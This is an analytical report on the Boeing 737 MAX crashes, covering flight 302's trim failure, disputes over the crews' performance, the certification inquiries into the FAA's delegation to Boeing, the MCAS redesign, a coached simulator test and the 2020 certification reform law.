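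### Why the hand wheel did not move

With the motor off, the pilots had to pull to hold the nose up. For the next two and a half minutes they pulled with an average force of 94 pounds, more than certification rules allow even for a short time. The captain kept asking the first officer to pull with him. The nose rose when both pulled and fell when only one did. Even so, they climbed from 1,500 to 6,200 feet above the airfield.

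At 05:41:47 the captain asked whether the trim was working. The first officer said it was not and offered to try it by hand. Nine seconds later he reported that manual trim was not working either.

Pilots turn the trim wheels by hand to move the stabilizer through cables and a long screw. This was very hard on flight 302 because the pilots were also holding the elevators up, and the airflow over the raised elevators loaded the screw against the direction they needed to move it. The load also grows roughly with the square of the airspeed. The first officer's display showed 267 knots at the first activation and 367 by the end of this period, an increase that raises the load by almost 90 per cent.

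Older training material for the 737 described a way round the problem. The pilots briefly let go of the column to take the load off the screw, wind the wheel quickly while the nose drops, then pull up and repeat. The crew needs enough height to do this and must be willing to let the nose of a diving aircraft drop further. The crew of Lion Air 043 didn't have this trouble with the wheel, probably because they had been countering the MCAS activations with electric trim before they cut power to it.

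The pilots of flight 302 therefore could not follow both parts of the instruction. They had to keep the switches at CUTOUT, but this disabled the motor, and nothing else was strong enough to move the stabilizer. On the 737 NG, one of the two switches cut off only automatic trim and left the pilots' electric trim working, but on the MAX either switch cut off both.

At about 05:43:11 the crew switched the power back on, against the directive. This made some sense, because the captain could then have trimmed the nose up for as long as he held the switch. But the recorder shows only two very short inputs, and nobody knows why they were so short. Five seconds after the second, MCAS activated for the last time, and the aircraft hit the ground at about 500 knots.

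### The official reports on the crews

KNKT listed nine factors that contributed to the Lion Air crash. Molloy (2019), in *Lion Air Flight 610*, summarises KNKT's view as being that Boeing set off the chain of events but that the crash also required other failures. The factors included weaknesses in the pilots' manual flying, use of checklists and communication that "had previously been identified during training", as quoted in AirlineRatings' *Lion Air MAX report finds Boeing, airline, pilots contributed to tragedy*. The first officer's record contains several examples, including one instructor's note from 2016 that he had difficulty controlling the aircraft by hand and another's from 2017 that he had the wrong idea of how to recover from a stall.

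The Ethiopian inquiry blamed the aircraft almost entirely. It gave the probable cause as repeated nose-down commands from MCAS and their "unrecoverable" activation, according to the text reproduced in AeroInside's *Ethiopian B38M near Bishoftu on Mar 10th 2019, impacted terrain after departure*. The head of the investigation criticised Boeing for not disclosing problems with MCAS early enough, according to Africanews' *Ethiopia state investigators releases final report on deadly 2019 Boeing 737* (2022).

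The NTSB (2022) objected publicly after the Ethiopian bureau left its comments out of the final report. It agreed that MCAS was a cause but rejected the word "unrecoverable" because it believed a crew following the existing procedures could have saved the aircraft. It wanted the probable cause to include the pilots' inadequate use of electric trim and their management of thrust. It also wanted the report to say that the airline had not prepared its crews to follow the instructions issued after the first crash. In further comments a month later, the NTSB (2023) repeated that the investigation had paid too little attention to human performance.

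According to Flightradar24's *Ethiopian 302 final report*, France's accident investigators, the BEA, also took the rare step of publishing separate comments. They thought the crew's actions and teamwork, especially before MCAS first activated, had contributed to the accident.

All three bodies had a stake in the findings. The NTSB is an agency of the United States, where the MAX was built and approved, and the Ethiopian bureau answers to the transport ministry of the state that owns the airline. The BEA had less at stake, so its agreement with the NTSB is a good reason to think the Ethiopian report says too little about the crew.

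The two sides also disagree about the sensor. The NTSB thought that an object, probably a bird, had struck the vane. The Ethiopian Aircraft Accident Investigation Bureau searched beside the runway and found neither a bird nor a vane. It pointed to electrical faults that had begun within weeks of delivery, and complained that the sensor's manufacturer had not examined faulty wiring as a possible cause. The sudden jump in the reading and the anti-ice warning four seconds later are consistent with a heated vane breaking off, but do not prove it. The answer matters more for deciding who is liable for the failed sensor than for judging MCAS, which should have tolerated either fault.

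### The airmanship argument

William Langewiesche, a writer and former pilot, made the fullest public case against the crews in *What Really Brought Down the Boeing 737 Max?*, published in the New York Times Magazine in September 2019. He argued that both crews lacked airmanship, the basic skill and judgement of flying, and that fast-growing airlines had been putting pilots in the cockpit who could do little more than follow routines. John Lauber, a former NTSB member who later worked for Airbus, argued more narrowly in AviationPros' *Final Report on Boeing 737 Max Crash Sparks Dispute Over Pilot Error* that investigators should have explored more fully why the Ethiopian crew did not act effectively, because otherwise the industry misses safety lessons.

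The critics' best evidence is that the engines stayed near take-off power, about 94 per cent, for most of flight 302. The overspeed warning began at 05:41:21 and continued to the end. Both pilots remarked on the speed, but neither reduced the thrust. Reducing it would have made the column and the hand wheel easier to move. A crew that suspects its airspeed readings is also supposed to switch off the autopilot and automatic throttle and set a known attitude and thrust, but the captain repeatedly tried to engage the autopilot.

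The cockpit displays explain some of this. The false angle-of-attack reading stopped the flight computer from sending valid commands to the automatic throttle, and the crew received no alert about it. It also raised the minimum safe speed on the captain's display above the aircraft's maximum permitted speed. The stick shaker and the speed display therefore indicated that the captain was flying dangerously slowly, while a clacking alarm indicated that he was flying too fast. Reducing thrust was right, but the first two suggested that it would make the aircraft stall.

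Chesley Sullenberger, the captain who landed an airliner on the Hudson River in 2009, answered Langewiesche in a letter to the magazine. He accepted that poor training is a problem worldwide but denied that it excuses the design. He had flown the accident sequences in a simulator and wrote that they looked at first like unreliable airspeed, not a runaway stabilizer.

The NTSB had made a similar point in 2019, three years before it criticised the Ethiopian report. It cited research showing that competing alerts can narrow a pilot's attention and delay the right response. It also compared the two flights with Air France 447, an Airbus that crashed into the Atlantic in 2009 after a series of failure messages did not help its crew identify the problem. This is consistent with the board's later comments, because pilots can make serious mistakes that a better design would have made less likely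 or less harmful.

The first officers' experience does not fit the airmanship argument well. The Lion Air first officer had more than 5,000 flight hours but did not find the right procedure, while the Ethiopian first officer found it with 361.

Boeing assumed in its safety assessment that ordinary crews would reliably cope with the failure, but two of the three crews that faced it did not. The critics are probably right that a very good crew would have saved either aircraft, but that does not justify an assumption about ordinary crews.

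### What the second crash says about disclosure

Sinnett's doubt about whether knowing of MCAS would have helped looks more reasonable after flight 302 than it did after flight 610. The instructions worked for identifying the failure, since a junior pilot recognised it and named the right switches in about half a minute. They helped much less with what the crew had to do next: restore the trim before cutting off electric trim power, control the speed, and trim by hand with a wheel that two busy pilots could not turn.

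A warning can also come too late to help much. SKYbrary's *B38M, en-route south east of Addis Ababa Ethiopia, 2019* describes the nose-down trim as increasingly difficult, and eventually impossible, to oppose. The same pull or turn of the wheel had less effect with every minute at high thrust, so the correct action at 05:40 was no longer enough at 05:42.

Boeing and the FAA could have made the bulletin clearer by making the trim step compulsory and placing it first. Practice would probably have helped more, since pilots cannot learn by reading how heavy the control column becomes or how long to hold the trim switch. The directive required a change to the flight manual but no simulator session. The captain of flight 302 had passed his last simulator check on 1 October 2018, four weeks before the Lion Air crash.

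## What the certification inquiries found, 2019–2021

The accident investigators explained how false sensor readings led to two crashes. Five inquiries examined why the FAA had approved an aircraft that could fail this way. One was by the NTSB, which had also taken part in the accident investigations. The five inquiries agreed on much of what had happened but differed over whether the certification system needed adjustment or had failed.

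The NTSB (2019) sent the FAA seven recommendations in September 2019, and the Joint Authorities Technical Review delivered its findings two weeks later. The Special Committee to Review the FAA's Aircraft Certification Process, a panel of aviation veterans appointed by the Secretary of Transportation, published its *Official Report of the Special Committee* (2020) in January 2020. Democratic staff of the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure finished their report in September 2020. The Department of Transportation's inspector general published a timeline of the approval in June 2020 (Department of Transportation OIG, 2020) and a full audit in February 2021.

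| Inquiry | Task | Main evidence | Diagnosis |
|---|---|---|---|
| NTSB | Draw lessons from the two accident investigations | Its own part in those investigations | FAA guidance let manufacturers ignore the effect of several alarms at once |
| Joint Authorities Technical Review | Review the approval of the flight controls | Briefings, and two weeks with Boeing's certification documents | The FAA knew too little about MCAS, and nobody assessed it as a whole |
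| Special Committee | Review the FAA's procedures, not the aircraft | Six months of briefings and interviews | An effective system that needs improvement |
| House committee staff | Investigate the design and approval of the MAX | About 600,000 pages of records, two dozen official interviews, whistleblowers | Commercial pressure, concealment and weak oversight |
| Inspector general | Audit the approval and the FAA's oversight of Boeing's ODA | Interviews and the timeline of the approval | Gaps in guidance and communication, and too little independence in the ODA |

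Their mandates explain some of the disagreement. The Special Committee called its approach "collaborative, not investigatory" and did not evaluate the assumptions behind MCAS. Its praise for the certification system therefore rests largely on briefings from people who run it or work within it. The House staff read Boeing's internal emails, but they worked for one party and chose their examples from a very large collection.

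The Joint Authorities Technical Review had a narrower task. In *Testimony Submitted to the Senate Commerce, Science and Transportation Committee*, its chairman, Hart (2019), said the team was not there to assign blame and did not measure how many members agreed with each recommendation. The FAA commissioned the review and supplied some of the members, but none of the FAA's members had worked on the MAX approval and Hart took no pay from the agency. Senate Commerce Committee investigators concluded that senior FAA leaders may have obstructed the inspector general's work, which is another reason that office's account may be incomplete.

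### Untested assumptions about pilots

The NTSB made the narrowest diagnosis, and the flight recorder data support it well. It found that FAA guidance let manufacturers assume pilots would respond promptly to a fault, without requiring manufacturers to consider what other alarms the fault would set off. The board asked the FAA to make Boeing reconsider its MAX assessments with all those alarms included, and to require the same of manufacturers of every other airliner approved in the United States. It also called for reliable methods of testing assumptions about pilots, and for cockpit systems that show a crew what to deal with first.

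None of the NTSB's seven recommendations concerns delegation. If the NTSB was right, FAA engineers following the same guidance could have approved MCAS without Boeing's unit members.

The Joint Authorities Technical Review reached a similar view of the guidance and added that the FAA had very few certification staff who specialised in human factors, the study of how people work with machines. It also found that Boeing's engineering simulator did not reproduce the force needed to turn the manual trim wheels, so a test pilot using it could not have discovered the difficulty that the crew of flight 302 had when they tried to trim by hand.

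The Special Committee was gentler, writing that some assumptions about pilots "may no longer be accurate". This was generous, because the international team had found no study supporting the assumed response times. But its proposals were practical. The committee wanted manufacturers to test several failures together, using pilots like those who would fly the aircraft, and to tell airlines what the safety assessment assumed. An airline that knew Boeing was counting on a response within four seconds could have checked whether its own crews were that fast.

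The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure linked the weak testing to cost. In 2012 Boeing cut 2,000 hours from the MAX's avionics regression testing, which checks that changes have not broken something that used to work, and considered cutting 8,000 hours of engineering simulator work. In 2013 managers rejected an engineer's request for synthetic airspeed, a computed speed that can be compared with the measured one. They objected to the cost and the risk that pilots would need simulator training. Synthetic airspeed might have helped a crew whose displays disagreed. It is less clear that more simulator hours would have changed MCAS, because Boeing kept the design even after its test pilot judged a simulator result catastrophic.

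### Scattered information or concealment

All the inquiries except the NTSB's found problems with the flow of information. The Department of Transportation OIG found that limitations in the FAA's guidance and processes led to a "significant misunderstanding" of MCAS, and that communication gaps further hindered certification. It also found that the FAA did not fully understand Boeing's safety assessments of MCAS until after the Lion Air crash.

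The Joint Authorities Technical Review found that Boeing gave the FAA its list of possible failures at the level of the whole aircraft, but that Boeing's certification plan did not require it to submit the corresponding safety assessment. The review team heard that regulators had agreed to this, but found no record of the agreement except the plan itself. The Special Committee found that nobody was required to give managers at Boeing or the FAA a single assessment of the total risk in operation.

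These findings are compatible with honest people losing track of a complicated project, but the House staff described a "culture of concealment" at Boeing. Better documents would help if information was merely scattered, and the international team wanted the FAA to reject any system description that a manufacturer had spread over several documents. If a company withholds information, the FAA needs to be able to enforce a legal duty to disclose it. The House staff argued for such a duty because no existing rule had required Boeing to reveal the catastrophic simulator result.

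Both explanations have some support. In 2013, Boeing made a deliberate decision to describe MCAS as an addition to an older system. But the MAX's chief project engineer did not know that MCAS relied on one sensor, and so could not have disclosed it.

### What the FAA's own engineers lacked

The Joint Authorities Technical Review and the inspector general both cited weak expertise at the FAA as a significant problem. The international team thought a staff shortage might have left too few FAA specialists on the project, and found that some of the engineers who did take part had limited knowledge of important technical matters. In 2021 the inspector general found that engineers in the FAA's Boeing office still struggled to combine certification work with oversight, and the auditors concluded that "much work remains" (quoted in Gates, 2021, *Watchdog highlights 'weaknesses' in FAA oversight*).

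The Special Committee accepted that the FAA needed new skills and perhaps more money, but it also used the shortage to defend delegation. It argued that FAA engineers, who often come from industry, can lose touch with the latest technology, while designees work with it every day. The FAA had about 7,500 designees and about 1,340 certification staff.

There is a good argument for delegating certification work to the manufacturer when the regulator lacks technical knowledge of a product. Boeing had plenty of people who understood the MCAS software, but the approval process lacked someone who knew how airline pilots behave when several alarms go off at once and who was prepared to doubt what Boeing said about it. Delegating more work to Boeing would not have supplied that person.

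### Pressure on Boeing's unit members

The most direct evidence on independence came from Boeing's 2016 survey of its unit members, carried out when certification work on the MAX was at its height. A whistleblower gave the results to the House staff. Of the respondents, 39 per cent perceived "undue pressure" and 29 per cent were concerned about the consequences of reporting it. FAA procedures require an ODA to protect its unit members from such pressure by the rest of the company.

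People can feel pressured without approving anything unsafe, and the percentages do not show how many respondents worked on MCAS. Still, Boeing had no obvious reason to exaggerate the problem in an internal survey. The second figure also makes a lack of formal complaints less reassuring, because people who fear the consequences of complaining may keep quiet.

The Joint Authorities Technical Review reported that the FAA's Boeing office had interviewed unit members and required the company to correct a problem with undue pressure. Boeing later paid $1.21 million to settle two FAA enforcement cases, HSToday reported. In one, the FAA alleged that Boeing had set up its ODA improperly and had pressured or interfered with unit members. The other included a similar allegation about the inspection of an aircraft. A settlement is weaker evidence than a court's finding, but the inspector general also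 concluded in 2021 that the ODA's structure did not make its members independent enough.

The Special Committee disagreed, writing that controls within an ODA guard against pressure from the company's business interests. That describes how the rules are meant to work, and the survey is better evidence of what happened in practice because its respondents were the people the rules were meant to protect.

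Unit members faced pressure, and Boeing's internal procedures also made it hard for them to speak directly to FAA engineers. The international team asked the agency to guarantee direct contact without fear of reprisal. The House staff listed four matters on which unit members had failed to represent the FAA's interests. Three concerned MCAS: the decision about how to describe it, the catastrophic simulator result, and a unit member's questions about repeated activations and false sensor readings. In the fourth, a unit member knew that Boeing was delivering aircraft on which the AOA DISAGREE alert did not work, but did not inform the FAA.

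Not all of this broke FAA rules, as the House staff acknowledged. It could also have happened without threats, since a unit member who raises a concern with colleagues and gets an answer may reasonably think the matter is closed. The questions about repeated activations are perhaps the most troubling case, because they were the right questions to ask. Delegation had put a capable person close to the design, as its defenders say it should, but the company could settle that person's questions without the FAA hearing them.

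### Overruled specialists at the FAA

Only the House staff treated commercial influence over the FAA itself as a central explanation. They called it regulatory capture, in which a regulator comes to serve the industry it is supposed to supervise. Several career officials had described cases in which FAA specialists judged a Boeing design potentially unsafe and in breach of the rules, but their managers sided with the company. These cases included disputes over the MAX's rudder cables and the 787's lightning protection.

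A manager can overrule a specialist without being captured by the company, because specialists disagree with one another and can ask for too much, and somebody has to decide. The House staff also collected cases in which managers sided with Boeing, so readers cannot tell from their report how often managers supported specialists against the company.

A draft survey of FAA safety staff in February 2020 suggests a wider problem. The MITRE Corporation, a non-profit research organisation, carried it out for the agency:

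| View or reason given | Share of respondents |
|---|---|
| The FAA will not address safety concerns or incidents | 49% |
| The FAA delegates too many certification activities to industry | 43% |
| Fear of retribution is one reason employees do not report safety issues | 34% |

Two crashes and a year of criticism had probably affected morale by then, and the 43 per cent who objected to the current level of delegation were not a majority. But the figure for fear of retribution is a little higher than the 29 per cent in Boeing's survey. The questions were different, so the comparison is rough, but it gives little reason to think that engineers could speak freely just because they worked for the government.

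In the disputes over rudder cables and lightning, specialists understood the design and objected to it, but the FAA's engineers knew too little about MCAS to object. The two disputes therefore do not explain the approval of MCAS. They matter more for reform, because returning work to the FAA will achieve less if its managers tend to take the manufacturer's side.

### Did delegation cause the failure?

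The Joint Authorities Technical Review believed that FAA involvement in certifying MCAS would probably have led to a safer design. The Special Committee, by contrast, warned against dismantling delegation, which it credited with helping to make American aviation very safe.

Its best evidence was that the FAA had been involved. The agency at first kept 58 of the 93 certification plans and 67 of the 129 flight-test plans for itself. It also kept approval of the flight controls, including MCAS, until late in the project, and included MCAS in its flight tests. If the FAA kept this work for years and still missed the danger, delegation cannot be the whole explanation.

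However, the FAA did not necessarily examine the work it retained. The committee said the agency delegated more as it "grew more comfortable" with the design and the testing. But the FAA delegated the MCAS safety documents after Boeing had made the system much more powerful, and without a full account of that change, so its growing comfort was a poor guide to the risk.

The committee also pointed out that designees may not approve new or unproven technologies. But that limit could help only if someone recognised that MCAS was new, and Boeing had described it as an extension of an existing system.

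Statistics do little to settle the dispute. The Special Committee reported that deaths on US airlines had fallen from 80.9 per 100 million passengers in 1996 to 0.6 in 2019, but those figures exclude both MAX crashes because the airlines were foreign. The committee also reported that US flight data contained no cases of runaway trim on the MAX. This is weak reassurance, because the fault is known to have occurred on only three flights worldwide and could easily have been absent from one country's fleet.

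Foreign regulators also allowed the MAX to fly, which shows that MCAS could get past government staff with no financial tie to Boeing. This weakens the claim that the conflict of interest was decisive. But a foreign authority normally builds on the FAA's work and does not repeat the whole approval, so a second approval adds little if the FAA's understanding was incomplete. The European and Canadian authorities also delegate some certification work, as the Special Committee noted, so they are not examples of a system without delegation.

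Later events give the international team's belief some support. According to the FAA (2020), while its own staff were making every finding on the MCAS redesign, the agency and Boeing reviewed the complete safety assessment and found another, extremely rare computer failure that would have required a quick response from the pilots. This suggests that close involvement by the regulator can uncover hidden dependence on pilots. But this review cannot be fairly compared with the first approval, because by then the FAA and Boeing knew from two crashes where to look.

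Boeing's engineers relied on assumptions about pilots that FAA guidance allowed, and they failed to update their assessment when MCAS changed. Delegation did not cause this mistake, but it probably deprived the FAA of a chance to catch it. Hart expected some delegation to become more necessary as regulators found it harder to hire leading technologists. The international team did not say in its recommendations whether the ODA was desirable.

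### Following the rules and making a safe aircraft

The Special Committee and the inspector general concluded that Boeing and the FAA had followed the established certification process. The Joint Authorities Technical Review found that they had also followed the Changed Product Rule. The Special Committee saw this compliance as a sign of good faith and recommended improvements. The House staff considered it the most damning fact, reasoning that if a compliant model could crash twice in five months, the certification system was "fundamentally flawed".

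The House committee's chairman, Peter DeFazio, had already replied to the Special Committee that certification had failed at "multiple junctures", in a statement quoted by Aviation Week's *FAA Certification Needs Tweaks, Not Overhaul, Special Committee Says*. Senator Maria Cantwell said the Special Committee's report "falls short", according to the Senate Commerce Committee's *Cantwell to Chao* (2020). Their objection has some force, because if an accident happens even though people followed the procedure, enforcing that procedure will not be enough to prevent the next one.

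Following the certification process does not prove that the aircraft met every design rule. The international team asked the FAA to look again at whether the MAX met the rules on the autopilot, stall tests and the contents of the approved flight manual. The certificate's data sheet listed the MAX as complying fully with a recent version of the autopilot rule. Yet its autopilot did not disconnect when the stick shaker started, and the team could not work out how Boeing had shown compliance. This mattered on flight 302, where the captain was able to engage the autopilot while his stick shaker was running, and it lowered the nose in response to false data.

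The team also found that Boeing had shown compliance with the system safety rules by using parts of several FAA guidance documents, but none in full. The team found no formal record of which parts applied. The FAA had delayed updating its main rule on system safety, so manufacturers could still use what the team called "geriatric guidance". An aircraft can comply with such outdated guidance and still be less safe than current engineering knowledge allows.

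Even up-to-date rules can cover only the problems that rule-makers foresee, and Hart argued that complex systems increasingly interact in ways that nobody has foreseen. He contrasted the MAX with the DC-10, which the FAA grounded in 1979 after an engine came off a wing, and the 787, which it grounded in 2013 after battery fires. Those aircraft had mechanical faults that made them unfit to fly regardless of who was in the cockpit, whereas the danger on the MAX came from a faulty system combined with pilots who did not know how to deal with it.

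No single institution was responsible for that combination. The FAA approved the design, but each country licenses its own pilots. The Special Committee noted that the FAA had no way to influence pilot training under foreign authorities. Some of those authorities nevertheless based their training on reports that the FAA's training board had written for American airlines. Each institution could follow its own rules without anyone checking that ordinary crews could fly the aircraft safely after a sensor failed.

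When a design has a novel feature that the existing rules do not adequately cover, the FAA can issue a special condition, which is an additional rule for that design. Like the limits on delegation, this works only if someone first recognises the feature as novel.

The Special Committee's main recommendation was to require manufacturers to have a safety management system, a formal programme for finding and reducing risks across a whole organisation. The FAA had adopted such a requirement for airlines in 2015, but not for companies that design and build aircraft. The Joint Authorities Technical Review also favoured such systems, and wanted safety staff to be independent of the designers and have the authority to influence the design.

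A safety management system could bring together risks that are covered in separate compliance documents, but the company would still run it, and managers could still ignore engineers' warnings. Whistleblowers told the Senate Commerce Committee that Boeing had not listened to engineers with specialist knowledge during the certification of the MAX and the 787.

One advantage of written rules is that an outsider can check whether a design meets them. A regulator who asks only whether an aircraft is safe has to rely more on judgement, and the House staff complained that FAA managers had used theirs in Boeing's favour. The NTSB's recommendations offer a way to keep rules checkable while covering more of what matters for safety. If a design is safe only when pilots respond in time, the manufacturer should have to test whether they do, with all the alarms they would face, and the regulator can then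 check the result.

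## Redesign, prosecution and the return of delegated authority, 2019–2026

The FAA grounded the 737 MAX on 13 March 2019, three days after the Ethiopian crash and after many other regulators had acted. China and Indonesia ordered their airlines to stop flying the aircraft on 11 March. Singapore, Australia, Britain and the European Union followed on 12 March, while the FAA was still saying it had no basis for a grounding. Canada acted on 13 March, hours before the FAA.

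In its 2020 review, the FAA said that it had waited for evidence linking the two accidents. At first it had only partial tracking data for flight 302. Better data arrived on 11 March, and FAA staff worked on them until the early hours of 13 March. Wreckage examined that day showed that the aircraft had been in a configuration in which MCAS could operate.

When a second MAX crashed minutes after take-off, the FAA had strong evidence of a shared cause even before the better tracking data arrived. It already knew that MCAS had a dangerous fault that Boeing had not yet repaired, and its own staff had estimated that the fault would cause about 15 more fatal accidents. Waiting for evidence is a defensible policy in general, since two crashes of a new model can have unrelated causes.

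### Why other regulators made their own reviews

For decades, most countries had largely accepted the FAA's judgement of American aircraft, moving "in lock-step with the FAA", as Lincoln Daily News' *U.S. ends Boeing 737 MAX flight ban after crash probes* (2020) put it. After the crashes, the European regulator, EASA, decided to approve the design changes itself and to review the flight controls more broadly than the FAA had proposed. The FAA had missed the fault in MCAS in its first approval, so its approval of the repair gave less reason for confidence than it once would have.

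Another reason for separate reviews, according to the FAA, is that it has to consider how airlines worldwide will use an American aircraft, while a foreign authority can judge the design against its own airlines and training.

These reviews were only partly independent, because Boeing supplied the same data to every authority. A second regulator could catch a mistake in the FAA's reasoning more easily than an omission in Boeing's data.

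The FAA lifted its ban on the 737 MAX on 18 November 2020, after a review it called "comprehensive and methodical" (Krisher and Koenig, 2020, *After nearly 2 years, FAA clears Boeing 737 Max to fly again*). Canada and the European Union let the aircraft return in January 2021. Chinese airlines did not carry passengers on it again until January 2023.

### The redesigned MCAS

Boeing kept MCAS, because without it the MAX would not meet the rules on how heavy the control column must feel. It changed the software in three main ways:

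| | Original MCAS | Redesigned MCAS |
|---|---|---|
| Sensors | Used one angle-of-attack sensor | Compares both, and does not act if they differ by more than 5.5 degrees |
| Repetition | Could activate again five seconds after the pilot stopped trimming | Activates once, and again only after the angle of attack has returned to a low value |
| Authority | Limited each movement but not the total | Stops at a stabilizer position that leaves the pilots enough elevator to control the nose |

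The sensors differed by about 20 degrees on the Lion Air flights and 59 on the Ethiopian one, so the comparison alone would have kept MCAS from activating on any of them. The other two changes matter if both sensors are wrong in the same way, or if one is wrong by less than 5.5 degrees. MCAS could then still wrongly lower the nose, but only once, and a pilot could hold the nose up with the column.

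Because the redesigned MCAS compares sensors, the aircraft loses it whenever a sensor fails. FAA pilots therefore flew the MAX with MCAS and the rest of the Speed Trim System switched off, and found that they could continue the flight and land safely. The FAA and Boeing also tested stalls with and without MCAS, and the FAA concluded that the aircraft met the stall rules either way. This finding answered the Joint Authorities Technical Review's suspicion that MCAS was producing the nose drop those rules require.

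Boeing also made changes outside MCAS. The two flight control computers now check each other's stabilizer commands and shut down a faulty computer. Because this check needs both computers, the FAA no longer lets airlines fly passengers with one out of service. The AOA DISAGREE message now works on every MAX. Boeing changed how the autopilot disconnects when the stick shaker starts, which had been a problem on flight 302.

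During this work Boeing found that some of the wiring for the stabilizer's electric trim broke the FAA's rules on wire separation, and it had to separate or reroute the wires. The fault had nothing to do with the crashes, but it meant that the design the FAA certified in 2017 had violated at least one written rule without Boeing's unit members or the agency noticing.

### How the FAA checked the redesign

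The FAA made every finding on the redesign itself, and this time it had one safety analysis covering the whole Speed Trim System and everything connected to it. Otherwise, its engineers would have had to trace MCAS through several analyses without Boeing's computer-aided design tools.

A separate panel, the Technical Advisory Board, reviewed Boeing's changes. Its members came from the FAA, NASA, the Air Force and a federal transport research centre, and none had worked on the original approval, according to the FAA's *737 MAX Timeline* (2022). The board gave Boeing and the FAA a list of items to complete before the aircraft could return to service, including the final fault trees for MCAS. Boeing had not drawn a fault tree for a false MCAS activation during the original certification.

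The FAA wanted the aircraft to stay safe after a stabilizer failure even if the crew responded slowly. To test this, Boeing and the FAA had four airline crews, three American and one foreign, each fly at least four of seven failure scenarios. One scenario was the loss of a sensor vane just after the nose lifts for take-off, much like the fault the NTSB suspected on flight 302. The crews received no instructions on how to respond.

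This was a much better test than Boeing's in 2012, because the crews were ordinary airline pilots and faced the failure along with the alarms it sets off. But if one crew in ten could not cope, a test of only four crews would miss the problem about two times in three (0.9⁴ ≈ 0.66). The redesign is more reassuring than the crew tests because it leaves much less for a crew to do.

The FAA also had Boeing measure the force needed to turn the manual trim wheels, and found it acceptable up to the aircraft's maximum operating speed. This finding is consistent with the experience of flight 302's first officer, who tried the wheel after the overspeed warning had started.

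### Simulator training

Every pilot at a US airline had to complete new training before flying the MAX again. The ground course covered MCAS, manual trim and the signs of unreliable airspeed. In the simulator, pilots had to practise:

- MCAS activating as the aircraft approached a stall
- a runaway stabilizer that they could correct only by hand, including with both pilots turning the wheels
- a falsely high angle-of-attack reading during take-off, with the airspeed problems that follow

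Boeing had spent years trying to avoid simulator training, so this was a large reversal. In 2019 the FAA's training board tested an early version of the new software and provisionally decided that pilots would need only ground training. Boeing itself later proposed the simulator session, partly because the aircraft had been out of service for more than a year, according to the Technical Advisory Board. The reversal was limited, because the session was required only once and the FAA did not raise the official level of differences training.

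The FAA evaluated the new training with the Brazilian, Canadian and European regulators, using crews from all four jurisdictions. The group was broader than the one used for the original decision, but it included no crews from Indonesia or Ethiopia.

### The argument over the stick shaker

Foreign regulators wanted pilots to be able to silence a stick shaker that activated falsely, as happened on the accident flights, by pulling its circuit breaker. The FAA agreed that silencing it was desirable but rejected this method.

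Six FAA pilots tried the procedure in 42 simulator tests. All of them eventually pulled the right breaker, but none did so both with their belts and harnesses properly fastened and without giving the task too much attention. One had to leave the seat. Pulling the wrong breaker could stop the shaking and cause other faults that the crew did not notice.

The FAA's decision also depended on its classing a false stick shaker as "major". Its guidance would have required a way to silence the shaker only if the effect were "hazardous". Boeing had also classed a false MCAS activation as major, and such activations later contributed to two fatal crashes. The FAA had better evidence for its grade, including tests with airline crews, and a false reading no longer moved the stabilizer. Its objection to pulling the circuit breaker was sound, but pilots still had no convenient way to stop the shaking.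 Canada and the European Union allowed them to pull the breaker.

### A coached recertification test

In December 2020, a month after the FAA cleared the MAX, the Senate Commerce Committee published an investigation based largely on whistleblowers' accounts. It found that Boeing had improperly influenced an FAA simulator test of how quickly pilots responded to an MCAS failure.

According to a whistleblower, Boeing officials told two FAA pilots just before the test to "remember, get right on that pickle switch", meaning the trim switch on the control wheel. One pilot, who tested aircraft for the FAA's certification staff, reacted in about four seconds, as Boeing's safety assessment had assumed. The other, from the group that advises on training, took about 16 seconds. A second FAA employee confirmed the details to the committee. The report gives inconsistent dates for the test, but July 2019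 fits its other evidence, because the whistleblower sent the FAA follow-up results on 7 August 2019.

Those results came from informal tests of three crews in a 737 NG simulator without MCAS. The crews took seven, nine and eleven seconds to identify a runaway stabilizer, and 49 to 62 seconds to correct it. All three recovered, but none identified the problem within four seconds.

The committee concluded that Boeing and FAA officials wanted the test to confirm the four-second assumption. The evidence of coaching is good, but the evidence of this motive is weaker. Department of Transportation lawyers would not let an FAA employee, whom the committee understood to be the slower pilot, answer questions about the test.

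The coached test shows a weakness in keeping findings inside the agency. FAA staff made the findings, but Boeing employees could still influence the evidence during a test. The test does not show that the redesigned aircraft is unsafe. The FAA later concluded that no failure of the trim system requires an immediate response, so a pilot who takes 16 seconds should still be safe. FLYING (2020) reported that families of the victims and the consumer advocate Ralph Nader criticised the FAA's review and what they saw as its close ties with Boeing.

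### What Congress changed

Congress passed the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act in December 2020. *Legislative Reforms to Commercial Aircraft Certification* (Elias, 2021) explains the act's provisions to members of Congress.

**Disclosure.** Manufacturers of large airliners must now give the FAA details of automated flight systems, including how they can fail, and report every failure that would be hazardous or catastrophic. They must also disclose any poor handling characteristic that they correct with software, as Boeing did with MCAS. They must keep disclosing new information as they learn it, so the requirement would have covered the March 2016 redesign of MCAS. Flight and operating manuals must describe automated flight controls and what to do if they misbehave.

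A company that breaks the disclosure rules can face a civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation. Boeing had promised Southwest $1 million for each MAX if pilots needed simulator training, so the penalty is small compared with the commercial incentive to stay silent. A duty to disclose also cannot help when the people filling in the documents are unaware of a danger, as the MAX's chief project engineer was.

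The FAA may not delegate a system safety assessment until it has checked the assessment's assumptions about pilots. Manufacturers must use realistic pilot response times and test aircraft with airline pilots of varying experience. Congress also restricted two of Boeing's sales practices. Manufacturers can no longer offer rebates tied to training, and they can promise a level of training before the FAA has set it only if they include a clear disclaimer.

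Since January 2022 the FAA has been able to approve or reject each person a company nominates for its ODA unit. This reverses its 2005 approach, when it expected to leave more of the choice to experienced companies. Congress also removed the 2018 instruction to delegate fully, according to the amendment notes in the U.S. Code's *Title 49—Transportation*. The FAA must assign advisers to unit members at large manufacturers, and neither the agency nor the company may stop unit members from talking to FAA staff.

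The Act makes it illegal for supervisors to interfere with unit members. It defines interference as "blatant or egregious statements or behavior", such as threats, or as giving members other work that conflicts with their unit duties. This would not cover the case of the unit member who asked about repeated MCAS activations and accepted colleagues' answers. The right to speak directly to the FAA might have helped if that person had still had doubts.

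Boeing still employs the members of its ODA unit, and a company office investigates their complaints of interference, then reports the results to the FAA. The FAA must audit each ODA unit at least once every seven years, with other inspections in between. The MAX took about five years to go from application to approval, so a whole certification project could start and finish between two audits.

### What the FAA has not finished

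The FAA accepted all 14 recommendations in the Department of Transportation inspector general's 2021 audit and said it would complete them by 2025, according to airfreight.news. The inspector general's office still listed two as open in June 2026.

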